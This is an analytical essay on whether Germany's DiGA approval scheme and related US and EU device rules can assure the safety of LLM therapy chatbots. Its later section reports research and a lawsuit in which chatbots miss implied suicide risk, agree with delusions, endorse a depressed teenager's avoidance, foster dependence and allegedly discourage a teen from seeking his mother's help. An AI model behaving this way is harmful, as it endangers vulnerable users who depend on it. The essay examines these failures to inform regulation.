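# Could prescription-app approval schemes assure the safety of AI psychotherapy tools?

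## Therapy chatbots and prescription-app schemes: the background

In a prescription-app scheme, a public authority reviews health apps and health insurers pay for the ones that pass. Germany was the first country to set one up nationally. Since 2020, its doctors and psychotherapists have been able to prescribe digital health applications, or DiGA (*Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen*), and the statutory health insurers, which cover about 73 million people, must pay for them. France, Belgium and Britain have their own arrangements, and the United States began a pilot in 2026 that resembles the German scheme in some respects.

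Mental health is the largest field in the German scheme, under which the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) decides which apps insurers must pay for. In *Digital Health Applications* (2025), BfArM's president, Karl Broich, counted 29 mental health apps among the 65 that had been listed by April 2025. Some therapy products now generate their own sentences, but the law behind the scheme dates from December 2019, about three years before ChatGPT, and its drafters had in mind apps that did not.

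### Scripted apps and LLM therapy tools

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on large amounts of text. It generates its replies word by word, so the same question can get different answers. An LLM therapy tool is a product that uses such a model to treat or relieve a person's mental health problem through conversation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, described a hypothetical one to its outside advisers in *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). In this example, a doctor prescribes the tool to an adult with major depressive disorder who has refused ordinary therapy, and the patient talks to it at home much as they would to a therapist.

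Older therapy apps can look conversational too. *Apps on prescription*, from Germany's Federal Ministry of Health (2026), describes how some DiGA for depression offer a selection of short pieces of information or exercises, let the patient pick the one that seems most relevant, and then follow up with more. Some of these apps also have a warning system for worsening symptoms, which may show the patient whom to contact or connect them to a telephone helpline. The developers of such an app write every sentence beforehand, so a reviewer could read them all, given enough time.

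Patients can type or say anything to an LLM, and the range of possible replies is too large for a reviewer to check them all. This is the main reason a review procedure that suits scripted apps may not suit the newer tools.

The German psychiatric society DGPPN, in *KI in der Psychiatrie* (2026), noted in November that many people take their psychological problems to ChatGPT or Claude, general-purpose chatbots that their developers did not build to treat mental illness. The society expects more from purpose-built applications. Whether a chatbot legally counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use its maker states for it.

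### What the tool consists of, and who controls it

The language model is only one part of a purpose-built tool. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of the other parts, using Unpacked, a service from the London company Limbic, as its example. Unpacked delivers cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT, a structured treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour) by telephone, through an AI voice. Innolitics, the consultancy behind the account, reconstructed the design from Limbic's publications. It sells help with FDA submissions, so it has an interest in the field's success, but its description is specific enough to be useful.

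When a patient sends Unpacked a message, a risk detector checks it for suicidal thoughts or a danger of abuse to others before the LLM receives it. If the detector finds either, the system refers the patient to a human. Otherwise, other models estimate the patient's state of mind, a decision tree that follows a CBT manual picks the next therapeutic step, and another model fetches suitable source material. The system combines all this into a tightly constrained prompt, and the LLM drafts a reply. A second group of checks examines the draft for harmful content and departures from the instructions before the patient hears it. Licensed clinicians supervise every patient. They review sessions, receive safety alerts in real time, and can take over the treatment.

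Other tools may have fewer checks or none of the human supervision, but the same five layers are a convenient way to describe them.

| Layer | What it does | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foundation model | Drafts the replies | Usually another company; the maker of the tool chooses which model to use |
| Written instructions | Set the model's role, method and limits | The maker |
| Reference material | Supplies exercises, treatment manuals, crisis contacts | The maker |
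| Safety filters | Screen the patient's messages and the model's drafts | The maker, though a filter may run on another company's model |
| Human back-up | Handles alarms, reviews sessions, takes over | The maker, or the clinic that uses the tool |

The maker therefore controls nearly everything except the foundation model, which generates the text. This is a general-purpose LLM, and its developer updates it for reasons unrelated to therapy. The FDA observed that such models may not themselves be medical devices and that their developers intend them to change rapidly. Innolitics adds that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic retire old versions as they release new ones, so a maker who is happy with a model cannot count on keeping it. A maker can avoid this problem by running a model with publicly available weights, such as Meta's Llama 3, on its own servers and leaving it unchanged. Limbic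 uses adapted versions of Llama 3 for some of its checks and has designed Unpacked so that the company can replace the conversational model.

The layers around the model also make mistakes. Limbic's risk detector scored 0.69 on a set of 2,626 messages. This is an F1 score, which combines the share of risky messages the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. If the two shares were equal, a score of 0.69 would mean that the detector missed about three risky messages in ten. Innolitics also suspects that the set included messages Limbic had used to tune the detector, which would have inflated the score. However, Limbic also excludes people with suicidal thoughts from the service at the outset, and the clinicians are there to catch some of what the software misses.

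### Permission to sell and a promise to pay

Whether a patient's insurer pays for a tool like this depends on two decisions that are easy to confuse.

The first is market access, which is whether a company may sell the product as a medical device. In the European Union, the product needs a CE mark, which shows that it meets EU requirements. For devices in the lowest risk class, the maker generally declares on its own responsibility that the product meets them. Riskier devices must first be examined by a notified body, a private organisation with official authority to check medical devices. In the United States, the FDA reviews most moderate- and high-risk devices before they go on sale.

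The second is reimbursement, meaning whether an insurer will pay for the app. Many companies have a CE mark but no insurer that pays. The two are easy to confuse in Germany because BfArM is a medical device authority and also keeps the directory of apps that insurers must pay for. Makers who apply to the directory already have a CE mark, which BfArM does not issue. BfArM looks at further matters such as data protection, interoperability with other health software, and whether the app improves patients' health or care.

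Products in the American pilot, Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO), can earn public money without the authorisation that devices of their kind would ordinarily need. According to the FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), the agency does not intend to enforce the requirement of authorisation before sale for the products it selects, as long as their makers offer them within a particular payment model of Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. In return, the makers collect and report data on how patients fare.

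### One app's way through the German scheme

An imaginary app, Seerose, shows how the German steps fit together. Its maker wants to treat depression in adults.

The maker first states that intended purpose, works out the app's risk class and obtains the CE mark. DiGA may belong to class I (the lowest risk), IIa or, since a change in the law in March 2024, IIb. Of the 27 applications BfArM received between that change and spring 2025, Broich counted 25 in class I, two in class IIa and none in class IIb.

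The maker then applies to BfArM through an electronic portal, perhaps after an advisory meeting. If it has already completed a comparative study of Seerose, it can ask for a permanent place in the directory. If it has only early data and a study plan, it can ask for a provisional listing, which is time-limited and lets insurers start paying while the study runs. BfArM has three months from the date of a complete application to decide. According to BfArM's *What is a Digital Health Application (DiGA)?*, the core of its assessment is examining the manufacturer's statements about the product's qualities and the evidence supplied for a positive care effect. That effect can be a medical benefit or, for the lower risk classes, an improvement in how care works for the patient, such as easier access to treatment.

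Seerose's chances at this point are not especially good. By 3 December 2025 BfArM had received 240 applications, 186 of them for provisional listing. Makers had withdrawn 127 before a decision and BfArM had rejected 28. Another 57 had led to a current listing, 16 had led to listings that had since ended, and 12 were pending. Makers who withdraw often reapply. Broich classed 68 of the 227 applications up to April 2025 as resubmissions. Mental health apps do better than most, with 29 of 38 first applications having ended in a listing.

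If BfArM approves Seerose, the app gets a public directory entry describing its proven or expected effects, and an eight-digit number of the kind that identifies medicines in German practice software. A doctor or psychotherapist can then prescribe it for, say, 90 days. A patient can also apply directly to the insurer with proof of the diagnosis. Either way, the insurer issues a code that unlocks the app. Private insurers are not obliged to do this.

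The last step is setting the price. The maker sets it for the first year, within limits. After that, the price is the one the maker has negotiated with the insurers' national association, or one set by an arbitration board if they cannot agree.

*DiGA-Report 2025*, written by Meskendahl and Bachmann and published by the manufacturers' association, reports that the directory held 58 apps at the end of 2025, 48 of them permanent and ten provisional. Patients had by then redeemed about 1.6 million codes, about 690,000 of them in 2025.

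### How many LLM tools have got through

None of BfArM's published criteria for what counts as a DiGA concerns how an app produces its sentences, so Seerose could in principle be scripted or run on an LLM. It is unclear whether any listed DiGA uses an LLM to converse with patients. The closest thing to evidence is the ministry's *Apps on prescription*, dated 31 July 2026, which describes mental health apps whose dialogue consists of choices from prepared material. But it covers only what "some" apps do and does not go through the directory product by product, so it does not rule out one or two LLM therapy tools among the listed apps.

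In the United States, the FDA had authorised no LLM tool for a mental health condition as of 29 September 2026. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, checked the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices on that date and found 1,614 authorisations, none for a generative AI product in mental health. ("Generative AI" is the broader term for models that produce new text, images or sound, including LLMs.) Moen writes for the maker of a mental health app, which is a reason for some care, but the result agrees with what Michelle Tarver, the FDA's head of devices, told the agency's advisers on 6 November 2025, when the list had a little over 1,200 authorisations.

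In its briefing paper for the same meeting, the FDA went further and wrote that it had authorised no AI device for mental health uses, generative or otherwise. That looks like an overstatement. Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, points to six AI aids for diagnosing autism on the agency's own list, and the briefing paper counts autism aids among mental health devices. The FDA has also cleared several prescription apps for psychiatric conditions, most recently one for schizophrenia in July 2026, but these do not hold open conversations.

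Unpacked comes closest to being an exception. Becker's Behavioral Health reported in *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* that Limbic was one of four companies in the TEMPO pilot by 21 August 2026. By then, Medicare patients could receive therapy from its AI voice. The FDA says it has "not yet" evaluated the effectiveness of the products in the pilot for these uses, though Innolitics interprets Limbic's selection as the FDA agreeing that there is enough clinical evidence to put the product on the market. Another participant, SonderMind, offers an app for depression and anxiety to accompany therapy or medication. MedTech Dive does not describe it as an LLM product.

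The FDA is still deciding what to require of such tools. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices (FDA, 2026) and asked for comments on how to assess risk, what to examine before sale and what to monitor afterwards.

### The argument for relying on a scheme

One hope is that a scheme like Germany's could give patients and doctors a list of LLM therapy tools they can trust, as it does for scripted apps. Such trust does not require a guarantee. The FDA requires "reasonable assurance" that devices are safe and effective, and assurance in that sense means good grounds for believing that serious harm is rare and that someone will deal with it when it occurs.

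The argument that a listing provides such grounds depends on all six of its premises. For example, a tool might do well in an excellent trial and then change, or a scheme might closely monitor its listed apps while most people confide in tools it doesn't list.

1. The scheme reaches the tools people use. Those who turn to an LLM with a mental health problem mostly turn to products that fall under the scheme, or would do so once it listed some.
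2. Listing checks safety. When an authority admits a tool to the directory, somebody has examined whether it can hurt people, as well as whether it helps them.
3. Evidence before listing reveals serious harms. If a tool made some patients markedly worse, or answered a suicidal patient badly, the studies and tests that its maker carried out would show it.
4. Exposure before proof is limited. Where insurers pay for a tool whose maker has not yet finished the evidence, the number of patients and the length of time stay small enough to be acceptable.
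5. Harm after listing is noticed in time. Patients, clinicians, makers or authorities detect the problems that earlier studies missed, and they do so early enough to correct or withdraw the tool.
6. The listed tool remains the tested tool. The product that a patient talks to today behaves like the one that produced the evidence, whatever has happened since to the model, the instructions and the filters.

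## Which therapy chatbots an approval scheme reaches

Whether an approval scheme covers a chatbot that people confide in depends mostly on how its maker describes it. Regulators decide whether a product is a medical device largely by its intended purpose, which they take from the label, instructions and advertising. Two apps could use the same model and give the same replies, but if one maker says its app treats depression and the other says its app helps people unwind, only the first app would be a medical device.

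### How the law sorts products by purpose

In the EU, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. The American definition is similar. *The Definitions of Health Apps and Medical Apps* (Maaß, Freye and colleagues, 2022) compares both with the German definition of a DiGA and finds that all three depend on intended use. A DiGA is a device outside the highest risk class whose maker intends it to help detect, monitor, treat or relieve an illness, or to help with an injury or disability. An app therefore cannot enter the German directory unless its maker claims a medical purpose for it.

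The EU's Medical Device Regulation excludes wellness apps, and the EU Court of Justice has confirmed that a product is a medical device only if its manufacturer specifically intends a medical use. This leaves little room to argue that a product is a medical device because of what it does in practice. *Emerging shadow health systems* (Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik, 2026) concludes that a maker can stay outside the regulation with disclaimers and careful product descriptions. The maker then also avoids the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act, which generally apply to medical AI because it is a medical device.

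### The risk class of an LLM tool for depression

Suppose the maker of Seerose, the imaginary depression app, rebuilds it on an LLM and lets it treat patients without supervision. The maker claims a medical purpose, so Seerose is a medical device. But the DiGA directory only accepts devices up to class IIb, so Seerose might no longer qualify.

The EU classifies most medical software under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation. Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Separate provisions cover software that monitors the body, and all other software is in class I.

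The EU also publishes guidance with worked examples. A working draft from May 2025, available from the trade association Pharma Deutschland, contains three examples about depression.

| What the software does | Rule | Class | Open to DiGA? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives results from which a specialist chooses the cognitive therapy | 11 | IIa | Yes |
| Scores depression from symptoms the patient enters | 11 | IIb | Yes |
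| Adapts the treatment of depression to its own diagnostic findings | 22 | III | No |

The new Seerose looks most like the software in the last row. Rule 22 covers therapeutic devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient. The standard example is an automated defibrillator, which analyses the heart's rhythm to determine whether a shock is needed. An LLM therapy tool estimates how the patient is doing from what they write, and uses that estimate to select the next therapeutic step. Limbic's Unpacked uses separate models to make the estimate, while a simpler tool uses the LLM itself, but this difference arguably doesn't matter under the rule.

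Seerose's maker could reply that a doctor has already diagnosed the patient, and that noticing someone sounds worse tonight is not a diagnosis. Rule 22 also applies only to "active therapeutic devices", a term the regulation ties to biological functions. A lawyer might dispute that conversation qualifies, though the example implies that software for cognitive therapy can. If Rule 22 does not apply, Rule 11 determines the class. The draft counts depression as a serious condition, and its risk table puts software that treats a serious condition in class IIb. Software that treats a critical condition goes in class III, so a tool that accepts suicidal patients might end up there anyway.

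Class IIb is therefore defensible for a tool that excludes people at high risk. For a tool that decides on treatment by itself, class III seems to me the more natural reading of the example, and that would keep it out of the directory. If a specialist supervised the tool and chose the therapy, it would fall to class IIa. The problem remains in the final guidance, which the European Commission announced in *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025). According to COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), the guidance still lists Rule 22 among the rules most relevant to software.

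German practice so far has been much more relaxed than these texts suggest. Even in the year after the scheme opened to class IIb devices, nearly all the applications BfArM received were for class I devices. Yet Britain's regulator, the MHRA, reads the same EU rules as putting almost all mental health software devices in class IIa or above, and the only class I examples in the May 2025 draft are a fertility app and a communication aid. For a class I device, no notified body checks the maker's choice of class before sale.

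The Commission proposed a new Rule 11 in December 2025. Software would be class I by default, and in a higher class if it deals with more serious situations or plays a larger part in the decision. A Commission official said at a meeting covered by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, that the aim was to avoid raising the class of software with limited impact on patients. The change would make little difference to Seerose. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2602170011*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, sets out the proposal as a grid in which software that treats a serious condition is still class IIb and software that treats a critical one is still class III.

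COCIR, which represents makers of medical imaging and health IT, objects that a maker could get its software into a lower class by writing that it "informs" care when a similar product "drives" it. COCIR would rather classify software by whether a health professional oversees the output. Its version would put a supervised tool for depression in class IIa and an unsupervised one in IIb, or III in critical situations. Neither version is law, and the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027 (Council of the EU, 2026). Changing Rule 11 alone would not settle whether Rule 22 applies, which matters because the strictest applicable rule determines the class.

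### The American line between wellness and treatment

The FDA sorts mental health software into three groups, and Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025) gives the agency's November 2025 examples. An app that offers daily motivational tips is not a medical device. An app that teaches a daily skill to people with diagnosed anxiety is a device, but the FDA considers the risk low and does not intend to enforce its device requirements. An app that provides therapy for a specific psychiatric disorder needs FDA review before it goes on sale.

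Wellness software can fall outside an approval scheme in two ways. First, the statute excludes software that is intended only to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, as Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains. Second, the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which replaced a 2019 version on 6 January 2026, sets a policy of not regulating low-risk wellness products, even if they might technically be devices. The law firm Hooper Lundy lists stress management and self-esteem among the permitted claims. According to Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026), the revision kept the formal definition but gave makers more leeway, particularly for wearables and other sensors. It probably changed little for a chatbot that promises help with stress.

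The low-risk requirement is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because it comes from the FDA's policy. The exclusion in the statute, as Covington describes it, depends on purpose, so a maker that mentions only stress and relationships can argue that its chatbot is not a device, however risky its conversations are.

The FDA limited the scope of its advisory meeting in a similar way. According to its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by explaining that the committee would discuss devices for mental health conditions and would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. This mostly excluded the general chatbots that people already used for support, although several public speakers brought them up.

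### Three products on either side of the line

When a person with depression talks to ChatGPT about it, the conversation is outside medical device law in Europe and the United States because the developer claims no medical purpose. BfArM therefore has no product to review.

Many people use generative AI for mental health advice, though estimates of how many depend on who is surveyed. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik cite OpenAI's figure of more than 230 million people a week who ask ChatGPT about health, but that includes physical health. In a national survey cited in *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* (Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues, 2026), 13% of American adolescents and young adults had used generative AI for mental health advice, including over 22% of those aged 18 to 21. The surveys collected in *A scoping review on the mental health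 harms of LLM-based chatbots* (August 2026) give 24% to 48.7%, but only among people who already use such chatbots. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

Patients in Germany redeemed about 690,000 DiGA codes in all of 2025, for illnesses of every kind. The first premise of the argument for relying on a scheme is that people mostly turn to tools within its reach. These numbers cover different populations, but they leave little doubt that the premise is false at present. The people outside the scheme's reach include some of those at greatest risk. Phillip Klein of the German psychiatric society warned in Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Chatbots bieten Risiken für psychisch kranke Menschen* (2026) that general language models could be especially dangerous for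 people with severe mental disorders.

Ash, an app from the American company Slingshot AI, is harder to classify. In its slides for the FDA, Slingshot called Ash a "consumer wellbeing app" for daily struggles such as stress and relationships, and described its underlying model as the first foundation model for psychology. In their paper, Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom worked for Slingshot, describe Ash as an AI "specifically designed to support mental health", with safeguards for suicide risk. A company can consistently hold that its app treats no disease and still expect some suicidal users. But the safeguards suggest Slingshot knows that users don't divide neatly along the legal line between wellness products and medical devices.

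Thomas Hull of Slingshot told the FDA's advisers that its chatbot, Ash, repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose and that they must use it alongside professional care. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, argued at the same meeting that the two categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can go quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Ash's stated purpose gives it a good case for staying outside device law in the United States. Britain's MHRA considers what software does as well as its purpose, and it counts an "AI coach / companion / therapist" as having high functionality. Slingshot withdrew Ash from Britain in January 2026, saying it was unclear whether a route for wellness products existed there.

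A prescribed tool for diagnosed depression is plainly a medical device in both Germany and the United States, because its maker claims to treat a disease. In Germany, the remaining obstacle to using the approval scheme is the tool's risk class. In the United States, the device category in 21 C.F.R. § 882.5801 covers prescription software that delivers behavioural therapy, but only as an addition to clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. The FDA's hypothetical tool would replace ordinary therapy, so it would probably need a new category.

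### Should function count for more than stated purpose?

Many critics think regulators should look at what a chatbot does. A bad answer to a suicidal person does the same harm however the app is labelled. Healthcare in Europe's *AI chatbots for mental health* reports that researchers in Dresden want chatbots that give therapy-like guidance to be regulated as medical devices. *Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI*, by the Austrian law firm DORDA, argues that device regulation should cover any chatbot that performs even partly like a device. It also notes that it is hard to prevent an LLM from making medical statements.

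Any capable general chatbot can hold something like a therapy session if a user starts one. I think this counts against classifying chatbots by function alone as much as for it. Under that rule, all of them would be medical devices, and their developers would need clinical evidence for whatever conditions users brought up. Regulators are unlikely to go that far, so a workable test has to cover some functions and exclude others.

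Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik suggest a narrower test. The Commission could presume a medical purpose wherever software processes clinical-grade health data and gives personalised health guidance, unless the maker shows otherwise. It could do this by adding such software to the regulation's existing list of products that count as devices even without a medical purpose, or it could instead add certain uses to the AI Act's high-risk list. The presumption fits ChatGPT Health, which can connect to a user's medical records. It is much less clear that it would cover ordinary ChatGPT when someone types about their sadness, because there are no clinical data to process.

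Opponents reply that regulation would deprive people of useful tools. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, argues that wellness chatbots do not meet the definition of a device and that treating them as devices would raise costs, starting with the FDA's $11,423 annual registration fee, and restrict access. Hull argued that existing rules already deal with the main risks of low-risk wellness tools.

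Ash's departure from Britain gives a little evidence on this. Stamatis and colleagues invited 7,415 former users to a survey a month or two later, and 393 responded. When asked what they had relied on most since Ash left, 27% named general-purpose AI, 8% a private therapist and 5% the National Health Service, while 26% said they had sought no support. Respondents had used Ash more than those who ignored the invitation (a median of ten sessions against two), so the survey probably overstates the loss for the typical user. It also didn't establish whether anyone was safer with Ash than with ChatGPT. It does support a narrower worry, that strict rules for purpose-built tools will send some users to general chatbots if those remain exempt.

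In the same survey, 78% of the 157 respondents who used general AI for support gave instant access as a reason and 74% gave cost, while only 18.5% had found it more helpful than the alternatives. A DiGA addresses cost because the insurer pays, but it is slower to get because the patient has to complete paperwork before the app unlocks. If a scheme listed LLM tools, I expect they would attract some of these people, mainly those already in contact with a doctor.

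A test based on function would not by itself bring general chatbots into Germany's DiGA directory. Device law is compulsory, but listing is voluntary, so a maker such as OpenAI would have to choose to apply.

### Why a maker might prefer to stay out

A listing attracts makers because insurers must then pay for the app. In its report for 2024, the German insurers' national association put the average price at about €540 in an app's first year and the average negotiated price afterwards at about €225. A controlled trial with a few hundred patients can easily cost €1 million, though costs vary widely. At €225 per prescription, a maker would need about 4,400 prescriptions to cover that sum. The 58 apps in the directory at the end of 2025 averaged about 12,000 redeemed codes each that year, so an app with average sales could recover the cost of a trial. But sales are unlikely to be evenly spread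 across apps, and the revenue also has to pay for development, support and any supervising clinicians. The maker of an LLM tool must also pay to run the model, and risks paying for a trial before learning that the product belongs to class III.

American makers know less about what they would earn. Medicare introduced billing codes for digital mental health treatment in January 2025, which let a clinician bill for supplying an authorised app and for the time spent each month managing the treatment. The codes first covered software that supplements supervised care. Medicare set no national price for the app itself and left the amount to its regional contractors, so a company planning a trial cannot look it up. Bradley Karlin of the federal health research agency ARPA-H told the FDA's advisers in November 2025 that payers did not yet cover fully standalone conversational tools. The TEMPO pilot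 has since given a few companies a way to receive Medicare payments.

The wellness route requires no efficacy trial, and Loeb & Loeb point out that going straight to market can make a large difference to costs and timing. The maker can charge a subscription and replace the model whenever a better one appears. In exchange, it can't claim to treat depression and usually forgoes payment from insurers. The claim may matter little for a consumer app, since people with depression will download it anyway. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Paranoid Android* reviewed all 116 comments sent to the FDA after the meeting and found some developers in favour of a framework that separates wellness tools from tools with clinical claims.

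A company with good trial results gains from a listing because it can turn them into revenue, while one with weak results, or none, does better to call its tool a wellness product. The directory may then contain good tools without affecting the worst ones.

Woebot is the best-known company to have found the medical route too hard. It had offered a chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy since 2017, with replies written in advance by its staff, and closed the app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, the psychologist Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorisation. The arrival of LLMs, which the agency had not yet worked out how to regulate, had made this harder. Her account may be incomplete, as Woebot also had to compete with free general chatbots. But if it is right, a company with scripted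 replies and years of research could not make authorisation profitable, and the maker of an LLM tool has more to prove.

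## The difference between proving benefit and proving safety

In medical device law, a safe product is one whose remaining risks are acceptable. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing these risks, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, makers must reduce risks as far as possible, and the remaining risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefit to the patient. So before anyone can call a therapy tool safe, someone has to list the ways it could hurt people, estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be, and decide how much risk is tolerable.

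Proving benefit is different from proving safety, and in some ways easier. The Bundesministerium für Gesundheit's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (2020), the ordinance that sets out the detailed rules for DiGA, requires the maker to submit a comparative study showing that using the app is better than not using it. A medical benefit means better health, a shorter illness, longer survival or a better quality of life. A study can show such a benefit with an average, but an average does not reveal how many patients did badly.

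### How an average hides the patients who get worse

Suppose the maker of Seerose, the imaginary depression app, runs a trial with 200 people, giving the app to half of them. Everyone fills in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, at the start and end. Clinicians commonly consider a five-point change meaningful to the patient.

| Result | 100 people with Seerose | 100 people without it |
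| --- | --- | --- |
| Improved | 80, by 8 points each | 70, by 3 points each |
| Stayed the same | 12 | 28 |
| Got worse | 8, by 5 points each | 2, by 5 points each |
| Average improvement | 6 points | 2 points |

Seerose's users improved by four points more on average than the other group, a difference far too large to put down to chance. But eight of them got markedly worse, against two in the other group. The app may have harmed the extra six, but even if it had no effect on worsening, a gap at least this wide would turn up in about one trial in ten. If the effect is real and Seerose reaches 12,000 patients a year (roughly the average number of codes per listed app in 2025), about 720 of them would get markedly worse because of it.

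A regulator might accept that, because many more people gain than lose, and doctors prescribe antidepressants knowing that some patients will react badly. But the regulator would first want to know who the eight were. If most had a history of psychosis, the maker could exclude patients like them. If two had attempted suicide, the average would be a poor guide to whether the app should be on sale.

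Patients who get worse during treatment may not have been harmed by it. The psychotherapy researcher Michael Lambert has estimated that 5% to 10% of adults in trials of ordinary psychotherapy finish worse than they began. Some of them would have got worse anyway, so a comparison group is as important for measuring harm as for measuring benefit.

Rarer harms may not show up at all. If nobody in a group of 300 patients attempts suicide, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would be 120 people among 12,000. The PHQ-9 questionnaire also misses some harms, because it has no questions about whether patients have stopped seeing their friends or can still get through a day without the app.

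The German ordinance requires makers to report their studies to international standards, and CONSORT, the usual standard for randomised trials, calls for an account of harms. Makers may also set out to prove an improvement in patient safety, one of nine kinds of improvement in care they can choose from, but a maker who promises less depression does not have to prove that safety improves too.

### The harms particular to conversation

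A therapy tool does harm mostly through its replies, so its potential harms differ from those of an insulin pump. Five come up repeatedly. Nearly all the evidence about them concerns general chatbots and consumer apps, so it is a good guide to which harms the maker of a prescribed tool should look for, but a much weaker guide to how often they would occur.

A chatbot can miss that someone is suicidal. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing Stigma and Inappropriate Responses Prevents LLMs from Safely Replacing Mental Health Providers*, sent language models and commercial therapy bots messages in which the danger was only implied. In one message, a person who has just lost their job asks about tall bridges in New York. Some bots expressed sympathy and then answered the question. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations,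 and psychotherapy consists of long conversations. This failure is well established, but nobody knows how often it leads to injury or death.

Chatbots' agreement with delusions is almost as well documented. In the same experiments, some bots failed to challenge a user who claimed to be dead. It is much less certain that such agreement makes people ill. *Delusions by Design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2025) gathered press reports of people whose delusions grew during long exchanges with chatbots. We can't tell from such reports whether a chatbot caused a person's psychosis or the person sought out the chatbot because they were already becoming psychotic. But the reports do make it plausible that agreement can worsen an episode that has begun.

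Encouraging avoidance is easier to overlook because it sounds kind. People with anxiety or depression often want to avoid what distresses them, and cognitive behavioural therapy works largely by getting them to face it. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, the psychiatrist Andrew Clark (2025) posed as troubled teenagers and proposed bad ideas to ten bots. Most went along with a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month. This was a small simulation with invented patients, so it shows little more than that the behaviour occurs. A patient might well rate such a reply highly and feel better for a week or two.

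An experiment on emotional dependence did not settle whether heavier chatbot use causes it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. The researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked more.

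Evidence is weakest for the risk that a tool delays human care. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his mother. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Even if a court accepted the allegation, one case would not show how often chatbots keep people from getting help. A study of delay would also need to establish what care patients would have received without the tool. If someone faces a six-month wait for a therapist, a tool may support them while they wait, or it may lead them to give up their place in the queue.

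Ohu, Burrell and Jones (2025), in *Public Health Risk Management, Policy, and Ethical Imperatives*, draw a stronger conclusion from this literature, that the dangers are already apparent in real-world use. Their commentary cites tests in which bots endorsed unsafe ideas in nearly a third of adolescent crisis scenarios. These tests used real products but invented patients, so they can show that a bot gives dangerous answers but don't measure injuries. A maker doesn't need an injury count to list a hazard, however, and this evidence is enough to list all five.

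### Who checks for these harms in Germany

The ordinance covers benefit and safety in separate provisions and requires different proof for each. The maker submits a study to show benefit, while under section 3 the CE mark normally counts as sufficient proof that the app is safe and works as it should. If BfArM has a justified reason, it may carry out further checks and demand documents from the maker, including the declarations and certificates behind the CE mark. Section 3 does not define "justified reason".

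According to an early edition of the *DiGA Leitfaden*, BfArM's guide for makers, the agency as a rule checks only that the CE mark is formally lawful. But a maker without the mark cannot enter the directory, even provisionally, and BfArM makes no exception when the notified bodies are all booked up.

Safety assurance therefore depends mainly on what happened before the maker applied. reuschlaw's *Der Cyber Resilience Act und Medizinprodukte* (2026) points out that device law covers digital as well as physical products and sets detailed requirements for clinical evaluation, technical documentation and safety reporting. Three pieces of work matter most for a tool like Seerose.

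The maker keeps a risk management file that records, for each hazard, what could happen, how likely and serious it is, what the maker has done about it, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. One entry for Seerose might concern a patient who hints at suicide without using the word. The maker might respond with a filter that screens every message and a clinician who handles the alarms, and include test results showing how many hints the filter catches.

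The maker also writes a clinical evaluation, which assembles data on the device's safety and performance. The data can come from the maker's own studies or, under certain conditions, from published studies of an equivalent device. Equivalence is harder to argue for an LLM tool than for a scripted app, since two LLM tools that follow the same therapy manual may answer the same patient differently.

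Finally, the maker controls how it develops and maintains the software. The usual standard, IEC 62304, covers requirements, testing, version control and the handling of faults. It has special provisions for components that somebody else wrote, such as a foundation model. The maker is supposed to specify what it needs from the component and review the known faults. That is reasonable for a database, but the developer of an LLM can't list every sentence that will go wrong.

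A notified body then audits the maker's quality system and examines technical documentation. For devices in classes IIa and IIb, it may examine only a sample of a company's products, but a company with one product can expect that product to be examined. This is a real outside check, though of a file that the maker wrote. If the maker has not listed emotional dependence as a hazard, the notified body has to notice the omission, and it has no generally accepted test for dependence to ask the maker to run.

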